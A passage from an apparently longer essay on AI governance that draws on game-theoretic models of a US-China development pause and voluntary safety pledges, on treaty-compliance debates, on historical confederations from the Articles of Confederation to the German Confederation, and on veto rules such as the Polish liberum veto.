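| Half | 3.45 months | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 6.89 months | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | 13.79 months | Never | Never | Never |

The model stops applying at month 31.8, because from then on the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up. Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause, which is more than three times as long as the baseline case supports.

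If both countries must do the same amount of safety research, and monitors can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, which extends the agreement to month 25.5. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind in capability, it could catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could not begin at the baseline cost.

The threat to restart must also be credible. In the baseline case, restarting is worth 1.0 to the wronged country and waiting is worth 0.6, so it would restart. Gan also tests the much higher risks in the scenario behind his technical assumptions, where a race has an 80% chance of causing catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than join a race, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the threat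 becomes credible, but the agreement can be sustained only until month 10.4.

When the risk of catastrophe in a race is much lower, about 28%, the threat of retaliation is credible from the start. But the countries gain so little from cooperating that, at the baseline cost, the agreement lasts only to month 0.1. Greater danger made restraint easier to sustain in the simpler race models, but in Gan's model it can also make retaliation too dangerous to threaten credibly.

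Gan's inputs are illustrative, and he says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The dates are therefore not forecasts of how long a real treaty would last. Even when the agreement can be sustained, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too.

Some of the model's simplifications make the agreement look more stable. In the model, monitors never raise a false alarm, and their findings are public. The model includes the money and other resources spent on monitoring, but not the risk that inspectors learn secrets that help a rival. China's objection to giving outsiders access to AI model weights is about this risk. A government that feared such leaks enough would refuse inspections even if they were free.

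Gan also simplifies in the opposite direction, by treating the moment when the follower overtakes the paused leader as decisive. In his simulation, however, a leader that waits out the full pause still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have less reason to cheat.

### Management or enforcement

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued in the 1990s that governments usually comply with treaties, and that most breaches result from ambiguous terms, a lack of capacity to carry out the treaty, or social and economic changes beyond the government's control, rather than from deliberate attempts to gain an advantage. They recommended managing these problems by settling disputes, giving technical and financial help, and making each member's conduct more transparent. They considered punishment costly and likely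 to provoke further retaliation. Ronald Mitchell, another member of this "managerial" school, added that retaliation often hurts members that have complied while barely affecting the violator.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but doubt that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They compare treaties to the programmes of school orchestras. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes if it switches to easier music. Governments can likewise choose treaties that require little, so high compliance may reflect how little they promised.

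A model of two countries that each charge 100% tariffs shows why deeper promises need stronger enforcement. As the agreed cut grows, a country gains more by secretly keeping its tariffs high, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two rounds of punishment are enough to support a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than 37.19%. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs and on how much the countries value the future, but deeper cuts need stronger punishment whether a court or the other members impose it.

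Downs and colleagues also compare actual treaties. The SALT II arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required cuts in launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, so high compliance with it may be weak evidence that it changed their behaviour. In world trade, by contrast, governments strengthened enforcement as they agreed to remove more barriers. A government that lost a trade dispute could once block the ruling and any authorised retaliation. Since the World Trade Organization replaced the old regime in 1995, retaliation goes ahead unless all members agree to stop it.

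Some breaches of demanding agreements were plainly deliberate. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, but a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, which ambiguity in the treaty does not explain. The treaty's failure to define a fortification partly explains why Japan also fortified some of its Pacific islands.

The control of oil pollution from tankers suggests that the two approaches can work together. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers released between three and thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required special ballast tanks, which inspectors could see. Ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school credited greater transparency. Downs and colleagues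 reply that transparency worked because ports could act on what inspectors found.

Their evidence that enforcement matters is suggestive, not conclusive. They cannot observe what governments would have done without a treaty, and they acknowledge that several arms agreements at the end of the Cold War brought deep cuts without strong enforcement. They attribute much of this to the political collapse of the Soviet Union. That explanation is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to test. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

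An AI governance body will probably have some members that can't keep their promises and others that choose not to. If a company carried out a safety test badly because nobody had a reliable method, clearer standards and technical help could fix the problem. They would do less about a company that skipped the test to release its model before a rival.

Downs and colleagues suggest that a body may be able to set and enforce more demanding rules if it admits only members that will seldom need to break them. This restriction would also keep the group small, and in AI it could exclude the developers whose restraint matters most.

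### Oil quotas as a test of deeper promises

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) sets production quotas, and each member has the usual cartel incentive to exceed its own quota while the others keep to theirs.

In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Colgan (2014) finds from four empirical tests that OPEC has little or no effect on how much its members produce. One test examines how production changes when countries enter or leave the organisation. Two others examine the quotas, which Colgan finds that members consistently exceed. Colgan argues that a cartel needs to set tough goals and meet them, and that OPEC fails to meet even the easy goals it sets.

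The energy analyst Michael Levi, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, questioned the comparison between members and non-members. Countries may join because their production is about to grow and leave because it is declining. If so, OPEC could be restraining production even though its members' output rose after they joined. Levi also discussed a weakness in the cheating test that Colgan acknowledges. If oil ministers expect everyone to produce 10% too much, they can set quotas lower and still get roughly the output they want.

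Low compliance is therefore as hard to interpret as high compliance, because members may break a demanding rule and still do more than they would have done without it. Levi found the other quota test more persuasive. In *Does OPEC Matter?*, he published a reply in which Colgan said his own claim was that there is no good evidence that OPEC is a cartel. This does not prove that OPEC never restrains its members, but it undermines the common use of OPEC as an example of successful restraint.

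Colgan calls the belief that OPEC controls the oil supply a "rational myth" that helps the organisation give its members political benefits. Members of a voluntary body can therefore have a reason to stay and keep it going even if its central promise has little effect.

### Pledges that expose only those who make them

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies pledges that come with sanctions. In the model, developers compete in pairs and either follow safety precautions or skip them. Precautions cost money and slow development. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, but a developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Successful strategies spread because developers tend to copy them.

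The results depend on the risk of disaster. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the model has these zones:

- Below a risk of 33%, unsafe development spreads and gives developers as a group the higher payoff.
- Between 33% and 78%, developers would do better as a group if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads.
- Above 78%, safe development spreads without a pledge.

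Before each race, the two developers can promise to take safety precautions. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If one then skips precautions, the other developer or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to promise can skip precautions without being punished.

Pledges can help even though developers are free to refuse them. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful strategy is to commit, be safe with others that commit, punish those that break their pledge, and skip precautions when the other developer refuses to commit. A developer that refuses therefore cannot exploit the restraint of a rival that uses this strategy. When punishment is not very efficient, allowing pledges makes unsafe development much less common in this zone than punishment alone does.

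At low risk, the option to refuse a pledge instead prevents what Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Punishment that is severe, easy to impose and applied to everyone suppresses unsafe development even where that development benefits the developers as a group. Pledges avoid this because developers that want to take risks can decline to sign.

The measure of collective benefit, however, counts only the developers' payoffs. At the speed given above, unsafe development can score better than safe development at a 30% risk of disaster because the measure leaves out harm to the public. If a disaster also hurt outsiders, society could want precautions at a much lower risk, and developers' freedom to refuse would become a serious weakness.

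The sanctions also have to be strong. In the main examples, punishment cuts a violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer. An outside institution that cuts the speed only to 1.0 achieves less in the middle zone. If punishing a violator slows the punisher as much as the violator, some developers commit and then cheat. The model also assumes that partners can see a breach and respond in the next round, whereas in Gan's model the main difficulty is detecting a breach.

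Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a violator's public reputation could serve as the punishment. For an AI company, that would work only if customers, employees or investors reacted strongly enough to slow it down.

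## Confederations that depended on their members' consent

The history of confederations covers decades in which members changed leaders, ran short of money and fought wars. The models of reciprocity and deterrence leave out much of this. The members were governments with their own armies and treasuries, and the central body usually had to ask them for troops and money.

### Hamilton's diagnosis

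In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published *The Federalist Papers*, a series of essays urging New Yorkers to accept the proposed United States Constitution. The country was still governed by the Articles of Confederation, which had taken effect in 1781. In *The Federalist 15*, Hamilton traced its troubles to one "great and radical vice", which was that Congress made laws for state governments, not for individual citizens. Laws for states are harder to enforce, because a court can fine or jail a citizen who disobeys but cannot jail a state.

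Three days later, in *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton considered how such a union could respond to a member that ignored it. Using force would require a large army, which the union could not afford and its members would not supply. The offender would rarely be the only state that had failed to pay, and the others would side with it. A large state could also win over its neighbours or find a foreign ally. Enforcement would therefore mean civil war. Hamilton expected the first such war to end the union, an outcome he called the "violent death" of a confederacy.

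Hamilton thought the Confederation was more likely to die a "natural death". He expected that states that had complied would stop complying too, rather than go to war with those that had not, and "the guilt of all would thus become the security of all". It would also be hard to say when force was justified, because a state that did not want to pay could always claim that it was unable to.

Hamilton proposed a central government that would deal directly with citizens through its own officers and courts. He knew that a state could still obstruct such a government, but argued that it would have to do so openly. When Congress needs a state legislature to act, the legislature can defeat a measure by doing nothing or by passing a law too weak to work, and voters may not notice. But a state can block a tax collected by federal officers only by stopping those officers, and judges and voters can see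 that this breaks the law.

Madison had reached a similar view in *Vices of the Political System of the United States*, notes he wrote in April 1787, before the convention that drafted the Constitution. His list began with the states' failure to supply what Congress asked for, which he thought followed naturally from their number and independence. He considered unanimous compliance unlikely because every common measure burdens some members more than others, and state politicians gain popularity by defending local interests. He added that distrust could stop every state from complying even if all of them were willing, a problem game theorists now call an assurance game. Edmund Randolph similarly complained, in a remark quoted in political scientist Keith Dougherty's *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods*, that every state used the probable default of the others as its excuse.

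### Requisitions under the Articles

Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress raised money and troops by requisition, setting a total and asking each state for a quota. The Articles obliged the states to meet these quotas but gave Congress no way to enforce them. Each state had one vote in Congress. Important decisions on war, treaties and money needed nine of the thirteen votes, and amending the Articles needed the consent of every state legislature.

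The states supplied a good deal during the Revolutionary War, though far less than Congress asked for. Returns that the War Department compiled in 1790 suggest they raised roughly half of the regular soldiers Congress requested between 1777 and 1781. They were slower to send money. In late 1781 Congress asked for $8 million for the following year, but by the start of 1784 it had received about $1.5 million, less than a fifth of that.

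State support fell further after the war, as Dougherty notes in *The Mystery of State Contribution*. New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the requisition of 1785, according to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787*, and town meetings in New Hampshire refused to pay because they could not. Calvin Johnson reports in *Impost Begat Convention* that the requisition of 1786 brought in no money from any state. By then the confederation was close to what Hamilton called its "natural death."

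The quotas also caused resentment because nobody agreed on how to calculate them. The Articles based them on the value of land, which the states never properly surveyed, and in 1783 Congress proposed using population instead. Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 21* that neither measured a state's wealth. In *The Federalist 22* he described how states had bid against one another for recruits to fill their troop quotas, which drove up the cost of enlistment.

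### Two import taxes and two vetoes

Congress tried to escape requisitions by asking for a tax of its own. On 3 February 1781 it proposed a 5% duty on imports, known as the impost, to pay the war debt. According to *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties, 3 February 1781*, published by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC), Congress had allowed the grant to take effect without the approval of any state whose legislature could not meet because of the fighting. But the Articles came into force less than a month later, and the grant became an amendment that needed the approval of all thirteen states.

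Twelve states had agreed to the proposed federal tax by the autumn of 1782. Rhode Island refused, arguing that the tax would violate its sovereignty. Virginia then withdrew its consent in December, which ended the proposal.

As concessions, the plan of 18 April 1783 limited the duties to 25 years and let the states appoint the collectors, although Congress could dismiss them and could fill any post a state left empty for a month. Congress also asked the states for another $1.5 million a year from taxes of their own choosing. *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties*, also from CSAC, prints the quotas. Virginia was to pay the most, $256,487 or 17% of the total, and the three largest contributors together owed 46%. New York owed 8.5% and Rhode Island 2%. Nothing in the plan would take effect until every state accepted it, after which no state could withdraw on its own.

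New York blocked this one. It had accepted the 1781 impost while British troops occupied New York City and its harbour, but repealed its acceptance in March 1783, before the British left. It then set up its own import duty. Johnson reports that this duty supplied between a third and more than half of the state's revenue and kept land taxes low. People in New Jersey and Connecticut who bought goods shipped through the harbour bore part of the burden. A federal impost would have taken this income from New York and shared it with the whole union.

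CSAC's *New York Chronology, 1777–1790* shows how long one state could delay the rest. The state senate rejected the new impost in April 1785. Congress asked again in February 1786, and in May the legislature accepted with conditions. New York would collect the duty through its own tax system and could pay Congress in its own paper money, which was useless for repaying Dutch lenders. Congress treated this as a refusal and asked twice more in August. On 15 February 1787 the state assembly declined to change its answer. Six days later Congress called a convention to revise the Articles.

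Johnson thinks a confederation with its own import tax could have survived with minor changes, at least until a later crisis. He admits this is speculation, but it is plausible because import duties supplied most of the new federal government's revenue in its first decade. His argument does not really contradict Hamilton's, though. An import duty falls on merchants, not on state governments, so a Congress that could levy one would already have begun to act on individuals.

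### A replacement outside the rules

The convention met in Philadelphia in May 1787 with instructions to revise the Articles, but it wrote a new constitution instead. The constitution would take effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so, and specially elected conventions rather than state legislatures would decide on ratification. The Articles permitted neither the nine-state threshold nor ratification by convention.

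Lowering the number of states required from thirteen to nine ended the single-state veto and changed what a state risked by refusing. When New York rejected the impost, the union continued as before and New York kept its customs revenue. If it rejected the Constitution after nine states had accepted, it would be outside the new union. Opponents of the Constitution had won more than 70% of the seats in New York's convention. While the delegates debated, they learned that New Hampshire had become the ninth state to ratify and that Virginia had followed. Johnson points out that New York City might have broken away to join the union, leaving upstate New York landlocked and paying the city's duties. On 26 July 1788 the convention ratified the Constitution by 30 votes to 27.

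Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates to Philadelphia, did not ratify the Constitution until May 1790, less than two weeks after the United States Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. The threat worked the same way as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

### Why the states paid anything at all

Free riding explains why states withheld money, but it predicts even less payment than Congress received. Suppose that a dollar spent on common defence is worth v dollars to the whole union. A state that gets a share s of that benefit, plus a private benefit worth p dollars, gains by paying a dollar only if

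s × v + p > 1.

Suppose v is 2 and each state benefits in proportion to its 1783 quota. For each dollar it paid, Virginia would get back 34 cents from the common benefit, and Georgia 2 cents. To be willing to pay, Virginia would also need at least 66 cents per dollar in benefits that non-payers did not receive, and Georgia would need at least 98 cents.

In *State Contributions and Private Interests* (2000), Dougherty tests whether such private benefits explain the states' payments. He compares each state's contributions with how close the Continental army was and how much of the public debt the state's citizens held. A nearby army protected a state's towns and bought supplies from its farmers. A state whose citizens held a lot of federal debt could expect some of its payment to return to them as interest. States were more likely to fill their quotas when they received these benefits.

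A later article, *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009), uses requisitions of troops to compare two accounts from the 1780s. Federalists, who supported the Constitution, said states contributed when the army protected their own interests. Anti-Federalists, who opposed it, said state politicians understood their duty to the union and contributed to meet its needs. The states mostly behaved as the Federalists described. Hamilton had likewise observed in *The Federalist 22* that states near the fighting strained to fill their quotas while distant ones did little.

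Neither pattern fully separates self-interest from duty. People close to the fighting could see more clearly what the army needed, and transporting food or recruits to a nearby camp cost less. The debt measure avoids this problem, but a state with many creditors was probably also richer and more commercial. Still, two different kinds of private benefit were associated with greater compliance, which is harder to explain by geography or wealth alone.

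The economist Russell Sobel denied that the states had a collective action problem and argued that Dougherty's account of their incentives contradicted the evidence. Dougherty replied in *Defending the Articles of Confederation* (2001) that the states' payments do not settle the question, which depends on whether the union got as much of its common goods as would have benefited the states.

During Shays' Rebellion in 1786, indebted farmers in Massachusetts took up arms and closed courthouses. Congress voted to raise troops, but the states did not provide the money, and Massachusetts relied on a force that wealthy Bostonians helped to fund. Cain and Dougherty (1999), in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, argue that the states had a common interest in suppressing the revolt and enough resources to pay for a national army. The states' failure to pay is better evidence of under-supply than unpaid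 quotas alone, since they could have found the money.

### The Dutch, Swiss and German unions

Other confederations lasted much longer than the American one, although they also depended on their members' consent.

| Union | Who paid | Who could block | Main outside threat | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, 1781–1789** | States, by quota; the largest owed 17% in 1783 | Five states on war and money; one on amendments | Britain, especially until 1783 | Members replaced it |
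| **Dutch Republic, 1579–1795** | Seven provinces; Holland paid about 58% | Formally, any province on war, peace and taxes | Spain, then France and Britain | French invasion and revolution |
| **Old Swiss Confederation, about 1291–1798** | Each canton paid for its own troops | Any canton, on most common matters | Habsburgs and Burgundy, later France | French invasion |
| **German Confederation, 1815–1866** | States, by population; Austria and Prussia supplied most troops | Any member on basic changes | Mainly France | War between Austria and Prussia |

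**The Dutch Republic.** The provinces that rebelled against Spain formed an alliance in 1579. Each province had one vote in the States General, and delegates often had to go home for instructions before they could agree to anything. Holland paid about 58% of the common budget. With the same v of 2, it would get back $1.16 for each dollar it spent, so it had reason to pay even if others did not. *The Federalist 20* describes how willing provinces paid first and later collected what the others owed, sometimes by military force. Hamilton and Madison thought this was possible only because Holland was stronger than all the other provinces combined.

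The Republic also set aside its unanimity rule when keeping to it became too damaging, as in 1648, when it made peace with Spain over Zeeland's objections. A stadtholder, usually the Prince of Orange, commanded the army and held office in several provinces at once, so he could press them to agree. The provinces went without a common stadtholder for long periods, but they turned back to the House of Orange when France invaded in 1672.

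The Republic survived without fixing its finances. In 1715, after decades of expensive war with France, the central treasury ran out of money and suspended payments for nine months. An assembly of the provinces met in 1716 to reform the system but failed to agree on any major change. The Republic then lasted almost eighty more years with much the same finances, so it had stalled by the definitions used for modern bodies.

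**The old Swiss Confederation.** The Swiss union began as a set of alliances among rural valleys and towns, and had thirteen full members, or cantons, from 1513. Its assembly, the Diet, had no regular tax, permanent executive or standing army. Delegates followed instructions from home, and a canton could usually ignore a decision it had not accepted. The cantons used majority votes mainly to run territories that several of them had conquered and ruled jointly. A canton that left would have risked losing the income and offices these territories provided.

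The Reformation divided the cantons into Catholic and Protestant camps, which fought four short civil wars between 1529 and 1712. None of these wars dissolved the union, contrary to Hamilton's prediction. The cantons agreed on a common defence plan in 1647, near the end of the Thirty Years' War, but several Catholic cantons later withdrew from it. When French troops invaded in 1798, the cantons failed to organise a joint defence and the confederation fell within weeks.

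The Swiss cantons rebuilt a looser union in 1815. In 1847 a majority of them fought a separate league of seven Catholic cantons and won in less than a month, with about a hundred deaths. The following year they wrote a federal constitution to replace the old union. Coercion led to a closer union in this case, although it helped that the majority was much stronger and treated the losers mildly.

German rulers founded the German Confederation in 1815, after the defeat of Napoleon. It began with 39 members. Its Diet in Frankfurt could decide many matters by majority, but changes to the Confederation's basic laws needed unanimity. The Diet could send members' troops to enforce its decisions. On paper, the federal army had ten corps, including three from Austria and three from Prussia.

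Austria and Prussia kept the German Confederation working while they agreed, mostly by consulting in private before the Diet met. They could then overrule the smaller states, and they cooperated against revolution. The confederation had no way to restrain either power. In June 1866 Austria persuaded a majority of the Diet to mobilise federal troops against Prussia. Prussia declared the confederation dissolved and won the ensuing war within weeks. This was almost exactly what Hamilton called the violent death of a confederacy, in which a large member resists the union's authority and wins several others to its side.

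### Rival explanations

The political scientist William Riker gave the best-known explanation based on outside threats. In *Federalism* (1964), he argued that politicians give up some independence to a union when they face a military or diplomatic threat or want to prepare for expansion. He was explaining why federations form, but his argument suggests that members should contribute less once the danger passes.

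A shared threat helps to explain when a confederation's members contribute and unite, but it does less to explain how long the union lasts. The American states' payments fell sharply after the peace of 1783. But danger seldom affects every member equally, and Dougherty's results show that a common enemy was not enough to make distant states contribute. The Dutch Republic needed the threat from Spain and France to unite its provinces at critical moments, yet it also survived about three decades of relative peace after 1713. Members of the German Confederation shared a fear of France for half a century, but Austria and Prussia still fought each other.

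A dominant member can pay for others and press them to do their share, as Holland did in the Dutch Republic. No American state was large enough to do this under the Articles of Confederation, and the German Confederation had two dominant members whose rivalry destroyed it. But the Swiss confederation lasted for centuries without a dominant member. Having one also makes the union depend on that member's finances. By the early eighteenth century, Holland had accumulated enormous debts and could no longer cover the costs of a great power.

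The evidence is most direct for local benefits, because Dougherty can compare thirteen states under the same rules. The Swiss case is consistent with his results, since the jointly ruled territories gave cantons a reason to stay that had little to do with the common good. Such benefits can keep members in a confederation without making them contribute much to anything else.

The Swiss union also asked very little of its members, which is the simplest explanation of its survival. The American Congress had to repay a large war debt and asked the states for money every year, so it met refusals that the Swiss Diet seldom risked. In the terms used earlier, the Swiss agreement had little depth, which made it durable in normal times but nearly useless when France invaded in 1798.

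Four unions are too few to separate these explanations cleanly, especially since more than one can apply to the same union. Holland was dominant and close to several of the Republic's enemies, and the Swiss combined low demands with local benefits and mountains that made invasion difficult. The comparison is more useful for rejecting simple rules. Voluntary contributions do not always make a confederation short-lived, and neither a common enemy nor a powerful member is enough to save one.

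### Were the Federalist authors reliable?

Hamilton and Madison wrote as Publius to win a vote, and CSAC's *An Introduction to The Federalist* says Publius was "not above deliberately misrepresenting" opponents, for example by portraying them as supporters of several separate confederacies. Hamilton also claimed that the history of every other confederation confirmed his theory. But the Dutch Republic was then more than two hundred years old, although a Prussian army had marched in during the autumn of 1787 to end a domestic revolt.

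Some economists reject the Federalist conclusion. *The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation*, an article whose full title adds "It Just Ain't So!", accepts that Congress had difficulty raising money but calls this a benefit, because a government that has to persuade its members is less able to spend on things they do not want. The argument has some force for projects that only a few states valued, but less for debts that the states had already incurred together or for suppressing a revolt that threatened several of them.

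Sources other than Publius support the main facts. Congress's accounts record the unpaid requisitions, and some later opponents of the Constitution had also seen the problem. Governor George Clinton of New York asked his legislature in 1780 to give Congress more power, years before his allies defeated the impost. Melancton Smith, a moderate Anti-Federalist, harshly condemned Rhode Island's conduct. Johnson's account needs similar caution because he openly describes the Federalists as the heroes of his story, but New York stood to lose revenue regardless of his sympathies.

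Opponents disagreed more about the solution. Several state conventions proposed an amendment under which Congress would first ask a state for its quota and could collect the tax itself only if the state failed to pay. The new government never tried this, so nobody knows whether the threat of direct collection would have made states pay their quotas. But Hamilton's choice between being ignored and going to war left out at least this possibility.

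Hamilton's own remedy, which the Constitution adopted, was to give the federal government power over citizens. This was not a complete safeguard either, since eleven states still tried to secede in 1860 and 1861. Hamilton had conceded in *The Federalist 16* that no form of government could always prevent the kind of conflict that splits a nation.

### From states to companies and treaty bodies

The risk of war in Hamilton's dilemma largely disappears for an AI governance body, which has no army to send against a company that skips its safety tests. Noncompliance can still spread, because companies that comply can see rivals gain from not complying and follow their example. A company can also claim that it lacked the staff or methods to keep a promise when it merely preferred not to.

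Hamilton's distinction between omission and open resistance also applies to audits of AI companies. If a pledge lets each company organise its own audit, a company can defeat the purpose by choosing a lenient auditor or defining the task narrowly. If an outside inspector has a right to enter, a company that wants to avoid scrutiny has to refuse access, which others can see.

For companies, though, Hamilton's remedy already exists, because they are not sovereign and a government can fine them or prosecute their managers. The signatories of the White House Accord are all American companies that Congress could regulate by law, so their reliance on a voluntary pledge reflects a political choice rather than the constitutional weakness of the Congress of 1786. Governments that join an international AI body are in the same position as the American states were. They can agree to let that body act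 directly on their companies, as members of the European Union do in some fields, but nobody can force them to.

The forces that held confederations together may be weaker in AI governance. An American state could not move away from its neighbours, and conquest threatened everyone within its borders, whereas an AI company shares no territory with its rivals and can survive the failure of a forum. Spain threatened the Dutch provinces from outside, while much of the risk from advanced AI comes from the members' own work. Rivalry with China might make American companies more willing to cooperate with one another, but it would also make it harder for the American and Chinese governments to agree on limits.

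Dougherty's finding that members paid more reliably when some of the benefit came back to them in particular probably carries over best, because it depends on incentives and not on armies or borders. The Dutch example is harder to copy. Holland paid for most of the common defence and was also the province with the most to protect. A leading AI developer that slowed down might bear much of the burden of restraint, but its rivals would gain the most from its delay.

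## How a veto stalls decisions

A veto is one member's power to stop a decision that the others want. It can come from a unanimity rule, which requires every member to agree, or from a consensus rule, which requires that nobody object. It can also be a special right, like that of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The states that blocked the American import taxes of the 1780s relied on a unanimity rule, and founders of voluntary bodies still choose similar rules.

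### Why founders grant vetoes, and what they cost

A veto makes joining safer for a government that fears being outvoted. The government can block any proposal, so it can let the body deal with more important matters. In 1945 the great powers insisted on a veto in the Security Council, which can order sanctions and authorise force, but accepted majority voting in the much weaker General Assembly.

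Giving every member a veto slows decisions, and the delay grows with the number of members. Suppose each member accepts a proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all n members accept it is 0.95ⁿ, which is 74% with six members, 36% with twenty, and under 4% with 65. If a proposal needed only fifteen votes out of twenty, it would pass more than 99.9% of the time.

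The calculation leaves out shared interests. If the twenty members formed four blocs that always voted alike, unanimity would succeed 81% of the time.

It also treats the proposal as fixed, but members can add something the objector wants (a package deal) or compensate the objector directly (a side payment). Suppose a rule is worth 3 units to each of five members and costs a sixth member 4. If each of the five pays the sixth 1 unit, they keep 2 each and the sixth comes out 1 ahead. However, the prospect of payment gives members a reason to object to proposals they would otherwise accept. The sixth could also hold out for nearly all of the 15 units that the others gain.

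Some losses are hard to compensate. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Fritz Scharpf, 1988) mentions losses that have no obvious price, such as sovereignty, and losses whose size nobody can predict. An AI agreement could involve both if it gave foreign inspectors access to model weights and delayed products whose value was still unknown.

### Veto players

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as a person or group who must agree before existing policy can change. In his basic model, a veto player accepts a proposal only if it is closer than existing policy to what that player wants. Policy can therefore change only if some proposal meets this condition for every veto player.

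Suppose the companies in an AI forum must wait four weeks between finishing safety tests and releasing a model, and they are considering changing the wait. A company that prefers six weeks will accept any wait between four and eight weeks, because any of these is closer to six weeks than the current four.

| Company | Preferred wait | Would accept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 weeks | 4 to 8 |
| B | 8 weeks | 4 to 12 |
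| C | 12 weeks | 4 to 20 |
| D | 10 weeks | 4 to 16 |
| E | 5 weeks | 4 to 6 |
| F | 3 weeks | 2 to 4 |

If only A, B and C belong to the forum, they can agree on any wait of up to eight weeks. Admitting D makes no difference, because its preference lies between those of B and C. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Admitting E lowers the limit to six weeks. F wants a shorter wait while everyone else wants a longer one, so once F has a veto, the rule cannot change in either direction. If any four of the six could decide, they could again extend the wait to up to eight weeks.

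The gap between members' preferences can therefore matter more than the number of members. Forty companies that all wanted between six and twelve weeks would have as much room to agree as A and C alone, whereas A and F have none.

Tsebelis does not assume that change is good. Whether observers should welcome a veto depends on whether they like existing policy, because a veto that stops members from tightening a weak safety rule also stops them from relaxing a strict one.

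### The joint-decision trap

To explain why European integration had produced "frustration without disintegration and resilience without progress", Scharpf started with what happens when members fail to agree. If governments founding a body can't agree, each remains free to act alone, so none will join unless it expects to benefit. But once they have a common policy, it stays in force until they agree to change it. A single member that benefits from the policy can therefore keep it in place, even if circumstances have changed and it now harms the rest.

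His main European example is the common agricultural policy, which kept food prices far above world levels. Farmers produced large surpluses, which taxpayers paid to buy, store and dispose of. Germany paid more into the budget than it received, but accepted the policy in return for a common market for its industrial exports. It also insisted on high prices to protect its own farmers. Governments had badly underestimated the cost, and by the time they realised this, reform needed every government's consent. Even the limited changes of 1984 came only after Britain threatened to leave and the policy was close to bankruptcy.

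The trap also protects the veto. Members that want to reform the voting rule often need an urgent decision on something else, and the defenders of the veto will compromise on that decision but not on the rule. In the 1970s the West German federal government needed help from the states against unemployment and inflation. The states cooperated, but gained revenue and more control over federal policy in return. If the federal government had fought them over their powers, it would have risked getting no help.

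Scharpf's argument excludes bodies that members can easily leave. An AI company that dislikes a pledge can withdraw, and is more likely to do that than to remain bound by it. His argument applies better to an AI treaty that gives governments something they could not easily replace, such as access to advanced chips.

### Rules that technology overtakes

When any member can veto changes to a rule, the rule can become outdated as the technology it governs changes. Suppose an agreement requires audits of all models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer can build a model as capable as those the rule originally covered with an eighth of the computing power, and avoid the audit. The agreement has become weaker although nobody has broken it or voted to change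 it. A government whose developers work just below the threshold benefits from keeping it where it is, and can veto a lower one.

Founders can limit how much a veto stalls decisions by agreeing in advance on what happens if members disagree. They could make a threshold expire after two years unless members renew it, so that no member could preserve an outdated threshold by blocking a new one. But a single member could then end a threshold that still worked by blocking its renewal. Founders could also let a majority adjust technical details, as the Montreal Protocol does.

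### The liberum veto

In the early modern Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, deputies to the parliament, the Sejm, represented regions whose nobles considered themselves equals, so they regarded outvoting even one region as a violation of that equality. At first this encouraged compromise. The historian Choińska-Mika, in *Liberum veto i polski parlamentaryzm*, describes deputies who weighed opinions instead of counting votes and tried to persuade those who disagreed.

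In 1652 Władysław Siciński, a deputy in the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, objected to extending a session beyond its time limit and left the chamber. His protest set a precedent for the liberum veto, or "free veto", and in 1669 another deputy ended a session early. Because the acts of a session formed a single package, an objection to one cancelled them all. If each of the chamber's roughly 170 deputies had independently had a 99% chance of letting a session finish, only about 18% of sessions would have succeeded.

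Between 1573 and 1763 about 150 Sejms met, and 53 of them, or 35%, passed no legislation. The veto ended 32 of these, or about 21% of all Sejms. Failures were most frequent late in the period. Only 8 of the 18 Sejms under Augustus II, who died in 1733, passed any laws, and LDK istorija's *Liberum veto* reports that only one Sejm escaped dissolution during his successor's thirty-year reign.

A foreign government that wanted to stop a reform in the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth had to bribe only one deputy to veto it. By one count, Russia sponsored eleven vetoes between 1697 and 1763. The historian Zielińska describes in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej* how Russia, with Prussia's help, protected the veto to keep the Commonwealth from reforming itself.

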